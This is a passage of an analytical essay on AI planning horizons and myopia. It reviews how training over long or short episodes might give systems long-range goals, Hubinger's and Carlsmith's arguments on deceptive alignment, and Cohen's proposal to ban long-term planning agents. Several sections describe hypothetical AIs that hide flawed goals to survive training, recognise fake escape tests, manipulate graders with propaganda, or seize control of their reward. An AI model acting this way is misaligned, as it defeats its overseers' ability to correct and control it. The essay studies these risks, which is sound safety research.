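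That expectation holds only if nothing else matters for the job. Suppose large companies choose people from the top 0.1% on some overall measure of suitability. If suitability follows a bell curve, those people average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. Their average test score, in standard deviations above the mean, will be 3.4 times the correlation between test scores and suitability. An average of 0.85 therefore implies a correlation of about 0.25, which is modest but well above zero. Executives also need experience, contacts and stamina, and selecting for those lowers the average test score even if a higher score is always an advantage.

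The scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations for firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 for those with 25 to 249 and 0.85 for larger firms. Doctors may score higher simply because medical schools select for academic ability. The data also covers only humans, while the dispute is about systems far beyond the human range.

Edelman granted that this "might be the weakest" point in the essay and that the lack of good evidence is a major reason he is uncertain about its thesis. He added that even if cleverer executives did better, short-term AI might give a human executive the same advantage. This fallback is reasonable, but it relies on the argument about AI advisors rather than on the Swedish data.

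### The weakening training signal

Barak and Edelman's next argument is about learning. Suppose that a system takes H actions and receives a reward only at the end. If each action has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a useful reward falls exponentially with H. Training then has almost nothing to learn from when H is large. The chance of avoiding every dead end depends on the risk at each step:

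| Risk of a dead end at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | less than one in 100 billion |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

They concluded that developers would train at least some powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next token. They argued that such a system would, by default, maximise the objective it was trained on. Their example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and the word "blah". The first few repetitions of "blah" are very unlikely, but after ten of them an eleventh is easy to predict. Suppose that each word of ordinary text adds 2 points to a model's prediction error, each of the first ten "blahs" adds 10, and every later one adds 0.01. Over 1,000 words, the total error is 2,000 points for ordinary text and about 110 for a string of "blahs". A model that minimised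 its total error over the text it generates would therefore write "blah" for ever, despite the high error at the start. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training scored each token separately.

Later progress has weakened this argument more than any other from 2022. Barak and Edelman wrote that year that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work from January 2024 to July 2026, describes its use on much longer tasks. When developers first trained language models with human feedback, a typical response ran to about 500 tokens. In training on hard mathematics, a model may now write more than 30,000 tokens before it receives a single reward for a correct answer. Agents that browse the web or repair software go through 10 to 100 or more rounds of action, often using 100,000 to 500,000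 tokens, and usually receive a reward only at the end.

The table suggests why this became possible. A model already trained on vast amounts of text makes far fewer fatal mistakes per step than one that starts from scratch, which moves it from the top row towards the bottom one. An agent can also recover from many mistakes, for example by running a program and fixing a faulty line of code. The decline is still exponential, but it sets in much later. The task horizons METR measures have grown over the same period.

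The signal remains crude, though. If an agent makes one bad tool call on its third turn and then acts correctly for dozens of turns, a single failing grade at the end penalises every turn equally. Zhang calls credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions caused an outcome, the core bottleneck. Barak had similarly observed in the comments that end-to-end learning takes more "tricks" to work as the horizon gets longer.

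Another of the 2022 premises was that a game-playing system such as AlphaZero can return to an earlier position and try a different move, while a system in the real world can't. Zhang proves that if a trainer restores the same state, tries two different actions and then continues under the same conditions, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of how much the choice mattered. With only a text log, the trainer may not be able to tell even whether an action helped or hurt.

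A log can fail to show whether an action helps. Suppose the irrigation controller pumps whenever the soil is dry and never when it is wet, the log doesn't record soil moisture, and the crop always survives. The crop might have died without water on dry days, so that pumping helps. Or it might have survived anyway, while pumping on wet days would have rotted the roots, so that pumping does more harm than good. The log would be the same in both cases. Long training runs have probably worked well in software partly because developers can often reset the environment, which they can't do with an aquifer.

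A run of 100 turns has many steps but may take little time. Training can repeat a coding task thousands of times, but it can't do that with a ten-year business strategy. So progress has undermined the claim that training can't work over long sequences of actions, but not the claim that it struggles to work over years. Developers may also choose a shorter horizon. A researcher interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2025) described doing this by stopping future rewards from influencing how training adjusts the current action.

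### Whether anyone wants a system with very long-term goals

Grace argues that an agent has reason to alter the world drastically only if it gives enough weight to outcomes far in the future compared with near ones. Someone who cares mostly about winning a timed chess game shouldn't use their time gathering money to invest in better chess-playing. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred, so the economic incentive to build AI systems with very long-term goals may be limited. She also says it is unclear that training on short-term goals naturally produces long-term ones, though it might. If AI systems mostly lack very long-term goals, even many with bad values would have no reason to take over the world.

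Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that people do have goals stretching over a century. More importantly, they argue that goals spanning only a few years would be enough to motivate a takeover. They think an AI capable of taking over the world would need less than a year to do it, so seizing control could be the most natural way to achieve a goal due in two or three years.

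Whether an agent does better by seizing resources depends on how far ahead it cares and how long seizing them takes. Suppose an agent can produce 1 unit a year by doing its job, or spend a year seizing resources and then produce 10 units a year. If it cares only about the first year, the job is better, producing 1 unit rather than 0. If it cares equally about the first three years, seizing resources is better, producing 20 units rather than 3. If seizing them took four years, an agent with a three-year horizon would never start, though a more capable agent might need less time, as with Holtman's N-step planner.

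This reply defeats the comparison with a hundred years, but not Grace's whole argument. A system that stops caring when a two-hour task ends still has little reason to pursue a scheme that takes a month. But companies are unlikely to want agents only for two-hour tasks. They will pay for agents that manage a project for three months or raise profits over a year.

Grace describes an incentive that is worrying for side effects. Developers have reason to build systems that look about as far ahead as their customers do. If customers care about the next five years and the aquifer will run out in twenty, neither they nor the developers have much reason to pay for a system that looks further ahead.

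### Would a short-sighted system correct itself?

Another reply is that a short-sighted system won't stay that way. Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that partial or inconsistent goals are unstable, at least in a capable agent. For example, a person who drops everything to chase ice cream will notice that this makes them worse at other things and try to change. Someone who refuses free money on Tuesdays will be annoyed about it on Wednesday. He adds that competent research needs at least some long-term goals, and he sees pressure towards consistency both during training and afterward. Some critics of Grace go further and expect any long-term part of a system's goals to grow as the system modifies itself.

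Gillen's examples depend on the person already caring about the later loss. An agent that discounts steeply but at a constant rate has nothing comparable to correct. Raising the pump controller's γ above 0.9 would produce a successor that gives up crops today for the sake of next season, which is a bad trade by the current controller's standard.

An agent with a sliding window can even have an incentive to shorten its horizon rather than lengthen it. Suppose that an agent cares only about the current day and the four days after it. On Monday it gives no weight to Saturday, but on Tuesday it will, and it may then sacrifice some of Wednesday's reward for Saturday's. If the agent could rewrite itself on Monday, it would better satisfy its Monday preferences by stopping its Tuesday self from caring about Saturday.

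The instability argument is more convincing for a system with mixed motives, such as a person or possibly a language model. If part of the system cares about next year, that part has a reason to restrain the rest. Even then, the system's preferences may not become consistent. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, considers bananas and oranges equal, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict and decides to value oranges and pears equally, but its preferences are still circular.

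### Small effects and the cost of attention

An ideal maximiser would act on any difference, however small. If one plan scored a billionth of a unit higher than another, it would choose that plan. But finding the best plan in a complicated world takes more computation than any physical system has. A bounded system has to decide what to think about, and checking for a possible effect is worthwhile only when

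(chance that the check changes the decision) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check

Grace concludes that every real goal-directed system is at best a "pseudo-agent", which pushes towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. As a weak example, she imagines a house-tidying robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The robot could be reliable and useful, yet it would not tend to look for strange new ways to get a house tidy. By the same reasoning, it would not tend to look for unusual harms, such as its cleaning fluid killing the plants.

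Grace also gives an economic reason to expect systems that fall short of full maximisation. If strong maximisers cause expensive surprises, customers will prefer milder systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. The market should settle on systems whose side effects are tolerable to their users. She notes that these systems will probably still have more agency than is best for society, because some of the side effects harm people other than the users.

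Jenner and Treutlein answer that the difficulty of the goal matters. A system can drive a car using familiar routines. But if humanity currently can't achieve a goal, any system that reliably achieves it must, almost by definition, use a new method, and they expect new methods to involve dangerous steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. This seems right for the hardest problems, and it also makes neglecting distant or small effects more dangerous, because habits that avoided harm with familiar methods may not do so with a new one.

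Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues against the hope that a superintelligence with a whole solar system to exploit would leave Earth alone because Earth needs so little. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this hope to expecting a man worth $170 billion to hand over $77, about the same share of his fortune. The man has no reason to give up the money just because it is a small part of what he has.

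Even a system with limited attention would have reason to consider taking Earth's small share of sunlight. Whether a gain is worth considering depends on its size relative to the computation needed to consider it, and Earth's share is still thousands of times the power that humanity uses. As computation becomes more efficient, even smaller gains become worth considering. An agent that valued human survival at even a billionth of the value of the Sun's total energy output would leave Earth's sunlight alone, but better foresight wouldn't give it that concern for humans.

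A system can attend closely to small effects and still be dangerous. The superintelligence in Yudkowsky's essay notices a tiny gain to itself and takes it, giving no weight to the enormous effect of leaving Earth dark. Grace's tidying robot, by contrast, is more likely to fail by never thinking about the plants at all.

### A million runs

Small effects matter more when many copies of a system repeat them. Suppose a company sells a pump controller to 1,000 farms. Each daily run causes the farm an avoidable loss of a tenth of a cent, which the controller's reward counts, but searching for that loss would cost one cent of computing. The controller is therefore right not to search on any single run.

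After a million runs, which takes less than three years, the farms have lost a total of $1,000. Checking every time would have cost $10,000, so the controller's policy is still cheaper. But a single one-cent check, followed by a rule that every copy applied, would have saved almost all of the money. That check is worth paying for when all the runs are considered together, but a controller that weighs only the results of its own run has no reason to pay for it.

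A small loss per run may be hard to detect. Suppose an effect lowers profit by an average of $0.001 per run, or $1,000 over a million runs. If the profit from each run varies randomly with a standard deviation of $1, the total over a million independent runs also varies by about $1,000 (the square root of a million, times $1). The loss reaches twice the random variation only after four million runs. A training process faces the same difficulty, because the loss lowers the reward but the learner has to detect it in the noise.

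Copying a controller also removes the protection that comes from people making different mistakes. If a million farmers each made a small mistake, some of the mistakes would cancel out, but a million runs of the same controller can all err in the same direction. If each run draws slightly too much of the village's water, the loss will not appear in the score however many runs there are, so someone has to measure the well to detect it.

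## How long-run goals could arise from training on short episodes

Training might produce a system that cares about next year even if it was never rewarded for anything beyond the current day. *Non-myopia stories* collects six ways this could happen and applies them to a stamp-collecting AI that receives a score each evening for that day's stamps.

The default expectation is that training on short episodes won't produce long-run goals. Suppose the collector is trained on one-day episodes and can place an advertisement on Monday that loses it 1 stamp that day and brings in 5 on Tuesday. Training uses gradient descent, which makes many tiny changes to a system's parameters, each in the direction that would have raised the score. The advertisement lowers Monday's score, so the update makes advertising less likely. The 5 stamps raise Tuesday's score, but training credits them to what the collector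 did on Tuesday.

Training a stamp-collecting AI on one-day episodes discourages concern for tomorrow when that concern reduces the number of stamps it collects today. If the AI rarely faces such a choice, the goals "get stamps today" and "get stamps" lead to the same actions and the same scores. Much of the disagreement is about which goal a system will end up with in such cases.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, defines the cut-off more carefully. Its "incentivized episode" is the stretch of calendar time over which an action's consequences can affect the training updates. Engineers may use "episode" for something shorter. If they review the collector's record at the end of each month and use the result to adjust how it behaves on the first of the month, the incentivized episode is a month long, even if the software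 treats each day as an episode.

### Imitating far-sighted people

A language model learns by predicting text, much of it written by people who plan years ahead. If a user asks how Elon Musk would run a business, a good answer has to reflect his long-term aims. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that a model could take on such aims by simulating someone who has them. A stamp-collecting AI built on a language model might start setting duplicates aside for a swap next spring, because its training text described hobbyists who spend forty years completing a set. Training that scores the AI daily may not fully remove this habit. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, show that models sometimes continue a text faithfully even when this goes against their later training.

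When a model's far-sightedness belongs to a character it is playing, it may last only as long as the model plays the part. A model that plays a patient hobbyist in one conversation can play an impulsive one in the next. A model playing a stamp collector would give better evidence of a lasting goal if it kept saving for next spring under many different prompts, after long daily training, and even when that meant getting fewer stamps.

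Michael K. Cohen, an AI safety researcher at UC Berkeley, is fairly unworried about training AI systems to imitate people. In an interview on the Center for AI Policy podcast, he said that an imitator might need more than human intelligence to predict a person's words, but that those words would advance any goal only about as well as the person could. He added that someone might retrain such a system to use its hidden abilities for another purpose. Of the six routes to long-run goals, imitation also seems the most likely to bring ordinary human scruples with it, since people who plan ahead often also care about how their plans affect others.

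### Goals without an end date

Another argument is that training may tend to find simpler goals, and open-ended goals are simpler. "Maximise stamps until 11:59 tonight" includes a stopping time that "maximise stamps indefinitely" doesn't need. Carlsmith argues, without relying on simplicity alone, that goals don't come with time limits by default and that making a system indifferent to everything after some moment takes extra work. For example, a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem could still care after five minutes whether anyone solves it.

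An open-ended goal is simpler to describe than the same goal with an end date, but how much this matters depends on how often the two goals conflict during training. As a crude model, suppose that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training finds it, and that the end date takes ten bits. The open-ended goal then starts out 1,024 times as likely as the one with an end date. If each day on which the goals conflict halves the open-ended goal's relative odds, ten such days wipe out the advantage. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to work on a maths problem and spends them writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve it within a century. The letter might be the best way to get the problem solved eventually, but it would earn a terrible score.

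The simplicity argument also compares the open-ended goal with an unusually clumsy short-term one. Carlsmith notes that a model could care that its answer is honest and be indifferent to anything the answer causes. That goal stays within the episode without mentioning a date. Similarly, a collector might just want to pick up any stamp it sees.

A system trained to collect stamps and scored each day may have neither a short-run nor a long-run goal. One reader of *Non-myopia stories* objected that daily scoring would produce a bundle of habits that had led to stamps in the past, rather than a system that looks for the action it expects to yield the most stamps. Another replied that a system that predicts and plans would outperform the bundle, because it can adjust before a habit stops working. The first reader doubted this for complicated environments, where a planner may choose actions whose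 results it has overestimated. A bundle of habits could still have long-run effects, but the simplicity argument wouldn't explain them, because it is about how a system represents a goal.

Carlsmith considers how reflection could turn habits into a long-range goal. A system might start with an unsystematic mix of impulses about stamps, reflect on them, and conclude that it "really wants" as many stamps as possible over all time. Some people have reached very long-term goals in roughly this way, through moral philosophy. Carlsmith gives this comparison little weight, because many people do difficult work without systematising their values, and plenty of reflective people still choose short-term goals.

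Carlsmith is more worried about how a system might measure time. In training, the collector might learn to get its stamps within 100 clicks, which always takes a few minutes. After release, it may wait days between clicks for a dealer to reply, so 100 clicks could take a month. Its goal would then extend well past the length of a training episode. Carlsmith thinks uncertainty about how systems measure time makes beyond-episode goals more likely. That seems right, though this goal would still be limited to 100 clicks.

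Developers can test for an open-ended goal and train against it, at least early on. They could repeatedly offer the stamp-collecting AI 1 stamp today or 10 tomorrow, and adjust it whenever it chose to wait. Carlsmith thinks this could work well while the system lacks situational awareness, meaning an understanding that it is a model in training. Once it has that understanding, an AI that wants stamps forever might take the 1 stamp today to avoid being changed. Taking the 1 stamp is therefore reassuring mainly when the system is too naive to see the purpose of the test, though waiting for the 10 is informative at any stage.

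### Selection by an outer loop

Developers sometimes put one training process inside another. In an example from *Non-myopia stories*, 100 stamp collectors learn in parallel, and gradient descent updates each of them every 10 days. Every 50 days, an outer loop replaces the 50 collectors that have the fewest stamps with copies of the 50 that have the most.

A collector that advertises every day loses 50 stamps over the 50 days but gains 5 on each of the last 49, for a net gain of 195. It will probably be among the survivors, even though daily scoring discourages every advertisement it places. The post notes that engineers who try different training settings and keep whichever works best are running a loose version of the same process.

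But the outer loop is much weaker than gradient descent. Sorting 100 collectors into 50 winners and 50 losers after 50 days yields about 96 bits, or just under one bit per collector. In that time, gradient descent makes five detailed updates to each collector. *Non-myopia stories* leaves open whether ordinary engineering choices exert enough selection to matter. An outer loop also has its own cut-off, because it selects for results before the next cull. That gives a clear reason to expect collectors to care about the next 50 days, but a much weaker reason to expect them to care about the next century.

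Researchers can test this route directly by training identical populations with and without the outer loop. Krueger and colleagues did so and found that the loop sometimes produced non-myopic behaviour. They also found some in a simple learner without an outer loop. No comparable evidence shows that tuning commercial models produces such behaviour.

### Deals between one day and the next

A stamp-collecting AI that cares only about today can still work toward a result tomorrow if someone rewards it today for doing so. In the simplest case, a dealer offers it stamps today in return for money tomorrow, and the AI makes sure that the money will be there. The AI doesn't need to care about tomorrow for this to work, but the dealer must be able to check that it will pay.

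A stranger possibility is that the collector cooperates with its past and future selves. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with its button, which gives +1 reward now and −10 in the next episode. An agent that presses every day gets −9 on every day but the first, while one that never presses gets 0. Today's agent might reason that yesterday's agent worked the same way and so probably made the same choice. Its own restraint would then be evidence that yesterday's agent held back too, which would leave it 9 points better off. Some philosophers call this kind of cooperation acausal trade, because neither side influences the other's choice.

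But yesterday's choice is already fixed, and pressing now adds 1 point whatever it was, so ordinary training should gradually remove the restraint. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects this from policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when it scores better than the alternatives, unless developers also select among whole policies, as the outer loop does. *Non-myopia stories* gives two exceptions. After training ends, no further update removes the restraint, and during training a deal might happen to raise the immediate score.

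An agent may also decline to press the button because it doesn't know what step it is at. Suppose pressing gives +1 now and takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks it has probability p of already being past step 1,000 expects 1 − 10p from pressing, so it refrains if p is above 10%. The same commenter finds this harder to dismiss than cooperation between copies, because training may do little or nothing to discourage it. A deployed system that is unsure whether it is still in training faces a similar choice.

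*Open Problems with Myopia* proposes designing agents that refuse all such deals and never doubt where or when they are. But these agents would do worse in some situations than agents that can make deals, which would give them a reason to rewrite themselves. One reader thought building them would be about as hard as aligning an AI.

Systems that want reward itself, rather than stamps, may respond to distant incentives if their scores can be revised later. Suppose the company can correct Monday's score on Friday. A collector that wants Monday's final score to be high then has reason to care what inspectors will find by Friday, even if it gives no weight to Friday's stamps. Developers could discourage delayed damage by auditing the consequences and revising old scores. An outsider who convincingly promised to revise them years later might gain the same influence. Whether late corrections influence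 the system depends on what it has learned to count as its reward. If it wants the number that feeds into the training update, a correction made after the update is irrelevant to it. Researchers could test this by announcing late corrections that never affect an update and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes.

If an agent refrains from pressing the button, varying what it believes about the previous day's agent would help to explain why. If it refrains only when it believes that agent was a copy of itself, it is probably cooperating. If it also refrains when it believes that agent was an unrelated program, and it is sure of the date, it probably gives weight to later episodes.

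### Graders who look ahead

The next route to long-run goals in *Non-myopia stories* comes from Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments against myopic training*. Many useful scores depend on someone's guess about the future. For example, a programmer might grade each new feature an AI adds to a product by estimating how many users it will attract. The AI receives its grade straight away, but to earn high grades it may learn to simulate what would happen after release and choose the features that would attract the most users. In the stamp collector's case, an expert might grade each evening's purchases by estimating what the collection will be worth in ten years.

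A short formula shows how little the immediate grade restricts behaviour. Let M(s, a) be the grade for action a in state s, and define a new reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. A far-sighted agent that maximises the discounted sum of R makes the same choices as an agent with γ = 0 that maximises M. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and an action with a grade of 9 leads to a state where the best grade is 10. Its reward R is 9 − 9 = 0, and its total value to the far-sighted agent is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as its grade. So any pattern of immediate grades, including one that favours elaborate ten-year schemes, has a far-sighted equivalent.

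Agents can behave identically for different reasons. Suppose an AI that collects stamps is graded each night on an expert's forecast of what its collection will be worth in ten years. Whether the AI wants only a high grade or a valuable collection, it will buy the same stamps as long as it agrees with the expert. But if it knows that the expert overrates stamps with birds on them, it will buy those stamps only if it is pursuing the grade. If it cares about the collection, it will buy the stamps it expects to be valuable and lose points in training. Training should therefore favour an AI that follows the expert's forecasts, including the mistakes, which makes this kind of training less likely to produce concern for the future than it first appears.

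The grader's forecasts can still cause harm. Knowing more about an agent's plan helps a supervisor forecast its effects, but it also gives the agent more chances to manipulate the supervisor. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Ngo in which an agent plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor who reads the propaganda may be persuaded to approve the plan. One who doesn't read it will be worse at predicting the novel's effects, and may have to reject anything whose benefits are not immediate and easy to explain.

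Defenders of immediate grading reply that people can refuse to approve steps that look dangerous. A grader who sees the collector draining a rival's bank account can mark that step down, however many stamps it would bring. This is an advantage over counting stamps, and Farquhar and colleagues' MONA method depends on it, but it lasts only as long as the grader understands the steps. Immediate grading is also one of the more practical ways to protect an aquifer with a short-sighted controller, because a grader who forecasts the water table can include next year's loss in today's score.

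### When long-range goals raise today's score

The last of the six routes has attracted the most argument. Suppose the collector has picked up a slightly wrong goal and wants only blue stamps. In a day it can find either 40 blue stamps or 70 stamps of all colours, of which 20 are blue. If it cares only about that day's stamps, it collects the 40 blue ones and scores 40, so training will push it to change. If it instead wants blue stamps for ever and knows how training works, it has a reason to collect every colour for now and score 70, so that its preference for blue survives until nobody is correcting it. The long-range goal raises its score every day, so training might favour that goal. Alignment researchers call a system that behaves well in training for this reason deceptively aligned.

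In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning. He assumes that training is so demanding that a system can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Such a system could have exactly the developers' goals, aim to find out what they want and do it, or pursue something else while behaving as they want.

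Hubinger argues that training would have to correct many small errors to produce either of the honest kinds, with less to gain from each correction. A goal of doing "whatever my instructor wants" still has to specify who the instructor is in every odd case, much as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may follow the wrong animal. Making a flawed goal long-term takes only one small change, and the system can then use its existing ability to plan to work out that it should play along in training. The flawed goal can also be very simple, while a faithful goal has to be as complicated as what the developers want. He concedes that playing along takes extra computation each time, so a training process that favours fast reasoning would make it less likely. He also guesses that models trained only to predict text won't become deceptive, because prediction is a simple enough goal to learn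 correctly.

Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could find a long horizon, because it proceeds by small improvements and a slightly longer horizon may not improve anything. Suppose a stamp collector prefers blue stamps, and training will last another 300 days and would remove that preference in 5 days if the collector didn't hide it. A collector that doesn't hide its preference gets 40 blue stamps a day for 5 days and 20 a day after that. One that hides it gets 20 a day until day 300 and 40 a day from then on. Hiding the preference yields more blue stamps only if the collector counts those it will get after day 305. Extending its concern from 1 day to 2, or from 100 to 101, gives it no reason to hide the preference, and it may lose points by preparing for the next day.

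Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend the near future with his family. A tiny adjustment to his synapses seems unlikely to make him devote his life to the distant future. Hubinger's story is most plausible if a system stores its goal separately from the rest of its mind, so that training can replace the goal and the rest will serve the new one. People don't seem to be built like that, and AI systems may not be either.

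He does not rule this route out. People once found it equally hard to believe that small steps could produce an eye, and training a large model adjusts so many parameters at once that intuitions about what it can produce are unreliable. The route is easier if a long-range drive has already arisen among many others, perhaps because it had no end date, and has started making the system go along with training. Gradient descent can then strengthen that drive a little at a time, improving the score at each step. This seems more plausible to me than the horizon suddenly lengthening, but one of the other routes must first produce the long-range drive.

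Another weakness is that a simpler correction may be available. *Non-myopia stories* acknowledges that training could instead give the system the goal "pursue whatever you think the training objective is", though it suggests that this might take extensive changes. But a model trained on much of the internet already has a fair idea of what following instructions means, possibly long before it has any long-range goals. Also, if gradient descent did select for any goal that makes a system try to score well in training, it might select a harmless one. Carlsmith's example is an AI that wants its developers to get raises and calculates that a high score will help.

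Good behaviour during training isn't evidence against this route, because Hubinger's argument predicts it. To test the argument, researchers would have to examine the system's internal workings or compare versions saved at different stages of training. The argument predicts that a system's concern for later episodes will grow after it understands its training, and that its scores will improve as a result. If this concern appears earlier, or without any improvement in its scores, another explanation is more likely.

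### Reasoning about the future without caring about it

Several of these arguments depend on whether a system can reason about distant consequences without starting to care about them. For example, the expert-graded collector needs to forecast prices ten years ahead, and a language model advising on a dam needs to think about the next fifty years.

Hubinger, writing as evhub (2021), hoped in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* that a myopic agent might do all the powerful long-range reasoning its users want and still never have a reason to deceive them. For example, the agent's only goal could be to give the answer that a particular trustworthy person would give. If that person would think carefully about the next fifty years, the agent has to as well, but only to match that person's answer.

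Critics in the discussion that followed granted that such an agent is possible but argued that it is very unnatural. Predicting what a good planner will do requires much of the machinery of planning, such as breaking a goal into steps, noticing obstacles and deciding what to think about next. Nobody knows how to build that machinery and prevent the system from using it for a goal of its own. The critics expect that if you searched for programs that think well about the long term, most of the ones you found would also pursue long-term goals.

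How well a system reasons and what it wants are separate matters. An agent that always prefers 1 paperclip now to 100 in a minute is odd but consistent, and learning more about next week's paperclips would not make it want them. This shows that caring about the future doesn't follow from understanding it, but it doesn't settle what training tends to produce, which was the critics' point.

One of Cohen's designs uses a physical barrier to try to keep an AI from caring about distant consequences, even if it can reason about them. A person and an AI agent work together inside a sealed room. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent might understand how its advice will affect the whole world, but nothing outside the room can affect its reward before the episode ends. Cohen concedes that this would be inconvenient for businesses that want an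 AI to act quickly in the economy.

An agent in the sealed room earns no reward for caring about the outside world, but it might still care. An agent that learned an open-ended goal in the room would keep that goal, and might give advice that earns slightly less reward in order to influence what happens after the door opens.

Researchers could test the critics' claim by training a system to give long-range advice, scoring it only on the quality of the advice, and then letting it give up some of its score to influence whether people follow the plan. If the system advised well but never gave up any of its score, that would be evidence that an AI can reason about distant consequences without caring about them, provided that it didn't recognise the test. Regularly giving up some of its score would support the critics. Until someone runs this test on capable systems, I would consider such a separation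 more likely than the critics do, but not likely enough to rely on.

### Training for the long run on purpose

All six routes explain how a system might come to care about long-run results that its training didn't reward, but developers can also reward those results directly. If a company wants the most valuable collection in ten years, it can lengthen the episodes, or score the collector on a forecast and correct the forecast as results come in. Carlsmith separately considers how episode length and deliberate training on long tasks affect the chance of beyond-episode goals. He also points out that developers who want a system to work toward long-term results may not want to limit its goals to the episode. One reader of *Non-myopia stories* thought the most likely explanation for a non-myopic system would be that nobody tried very hard to prevent it.

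Grace's doubts about demand apply to goals that span a century, not five years. Developers also have the most control over what a system cares about when they deliberately train it to have long-run goals.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, proposes preventing anyone from building the most capable long-term planning agents. It defines such an agent, as quoted in an interview with Cohen, as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. The central example is a system trained by reinforcement learning with long horizons. If people give an advanced agent the goal of maximising its reward and may later withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove their control.

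Cohen assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and gathers information when doing so is worthwhile. He also assumes that it doesn't rule out in advance that interfering with its own reward signal would bring high reward, that trying this wouldn't require an extreme sacrifice, and that the agent has some way of taking control that it can expect to succeed. He argues that an agent meeting all these conditions would seize control of its reward and then keep using resources to make an interruption ever less likely. He doesn't claim that every agent meets them, or that developers are bound to build one that does.

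Cohen and colleagues argue for a ban rather than a safety test because they don't think a test would work. A realistic test of whether an agent would escape human control has to give it a chance to escape, and it might take that chance. A fake opportunity is safer, but an agent that recognises the fake will behave well until its release. Cohen expects that researchers could publish hundreds of reassuring papers about fake opportunities before an agent recognised them as fake. The proposal would therefore forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the research center where Cohen was a fellow, describes this as putting safeguards in place before problems arise. Cohen would relax the rules once researchers could show that such an agent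 was safe.

The ban would also cover harmless and useful agents. Cohen accepts this, and says that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody yet knows how to tell which ones. That is a reasonable answer for agents that could escape human control, but it makes the proposal depend heavily on where regulators set the capability threshold. If they set it too low, they would forbid far-sighted controllers that conserve groundwater along with agents that might seize power.

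Because the definition depends on what an algorithm is designed to do, it would also miss a system that accidentally picked up a long-range goal from daily training. An agent graded immediately by a forecaster that predicts ten years ahead is a borderline case, since its training covers only one step at a time but its plans may extend for a decade. Current chatbots are also hard to classify. Cohen calls them reinforcement learners in the technical sense, but he thinks most of their strength comes from imitating human text.

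Regulators would also need a measure of capability, and the computing power used in training is a natural candidate. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) instead proposes using how far a system acts on its own. Autonomy is easier to observe than a goal, and a rule based on it would cover a system whose long-range goals arose by accident. But the rule would treat an agent that carries out a thousand harmless steps as a greater concern than one that gives a single piece of advice as part of a fifty-year plan.

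## Planning horizon and overlooked side effects

A longer planning horizon makes an agent less likely to cause harm only if its objective gives weight to the thing harmed or the agent will need that thing later. Otherwise, the agent stays just as careless about immediate harms and may cause new ones, because long-term plans often take space, materials and options from other people.

A harm counted in the objective is not strictly a side effect, but it looks the same to whoever finds the damage, so comparing the two is useful.

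### Four cases

Suppose a robot moves pallets in a building it shares with a repair workshop. Ordinary work earns it 1 unit of reward per step, and it has two alternatives. It can drag a heavy pallet instead of lifting it, which earns 1 extra unit immediately but weakens the floor. The floor cracks 40 steps later, and the workshop loses 10 units. The robot can also spend five steps building shelves across the shared corridor, earning nothing while it builds, and then earn 2 units per step forever. Once the shelves are up, the workshop loses 3 units per step.

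If the reward counts the workshop's losses, dragging the pallet gains the robot 1 unit now, at a discounted future loss of 10γ⁴⁰ units. That loss is 0.001 units at γ = 0.8 and 6.7 at γ = 0.99, so only the far-sighted robot lifts the pallet instead of dragging it. Neither robot builds the shelves, because doing so would give it 2 − 3 = −1 unit a step instead of 1.

If the reward leaves out the workshop, dragging incurs no penalty at any γ. The discounted return from the shelves minus that from ordinary work is (2γ⁵ − 1)/(1 − γ), which is about −1.7 at γ = 0.8 and 90 at γ = 0.99.

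| | Reward counts the workshop's losses | Reward leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon (γ = 0.8) | Cracks the floor | Cracks the floor |
| Long horizon (γ = 0.99) | Does no harm | Cracks the floor and blocks the corridor |

Lengthening the horizon removes a harm in the left column and adds one in the right. The short-sighted robot behaves the same way in both columns, so adding the workshop's losses to its reward achieves nothing here. (It would stop the robot from knocking over a workbench today.)

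The table covers a robot that foresees both harms and won't need to use the corridor. It leaves out long plans that take nothing from anyone. The theorems on power-seeking suggest that taking options is common among optimal far-sighted agents, but only under restrictive assumptions.

Turner credits an extreme version of the bottom-right case to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In it, an AI whose only goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computing hardware. It may correctly predict that people would disapprove. But leaving resources for them would lower its chance of finding a proof, so the prediction doesn't change its plan.

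### A car that looks too near or too far

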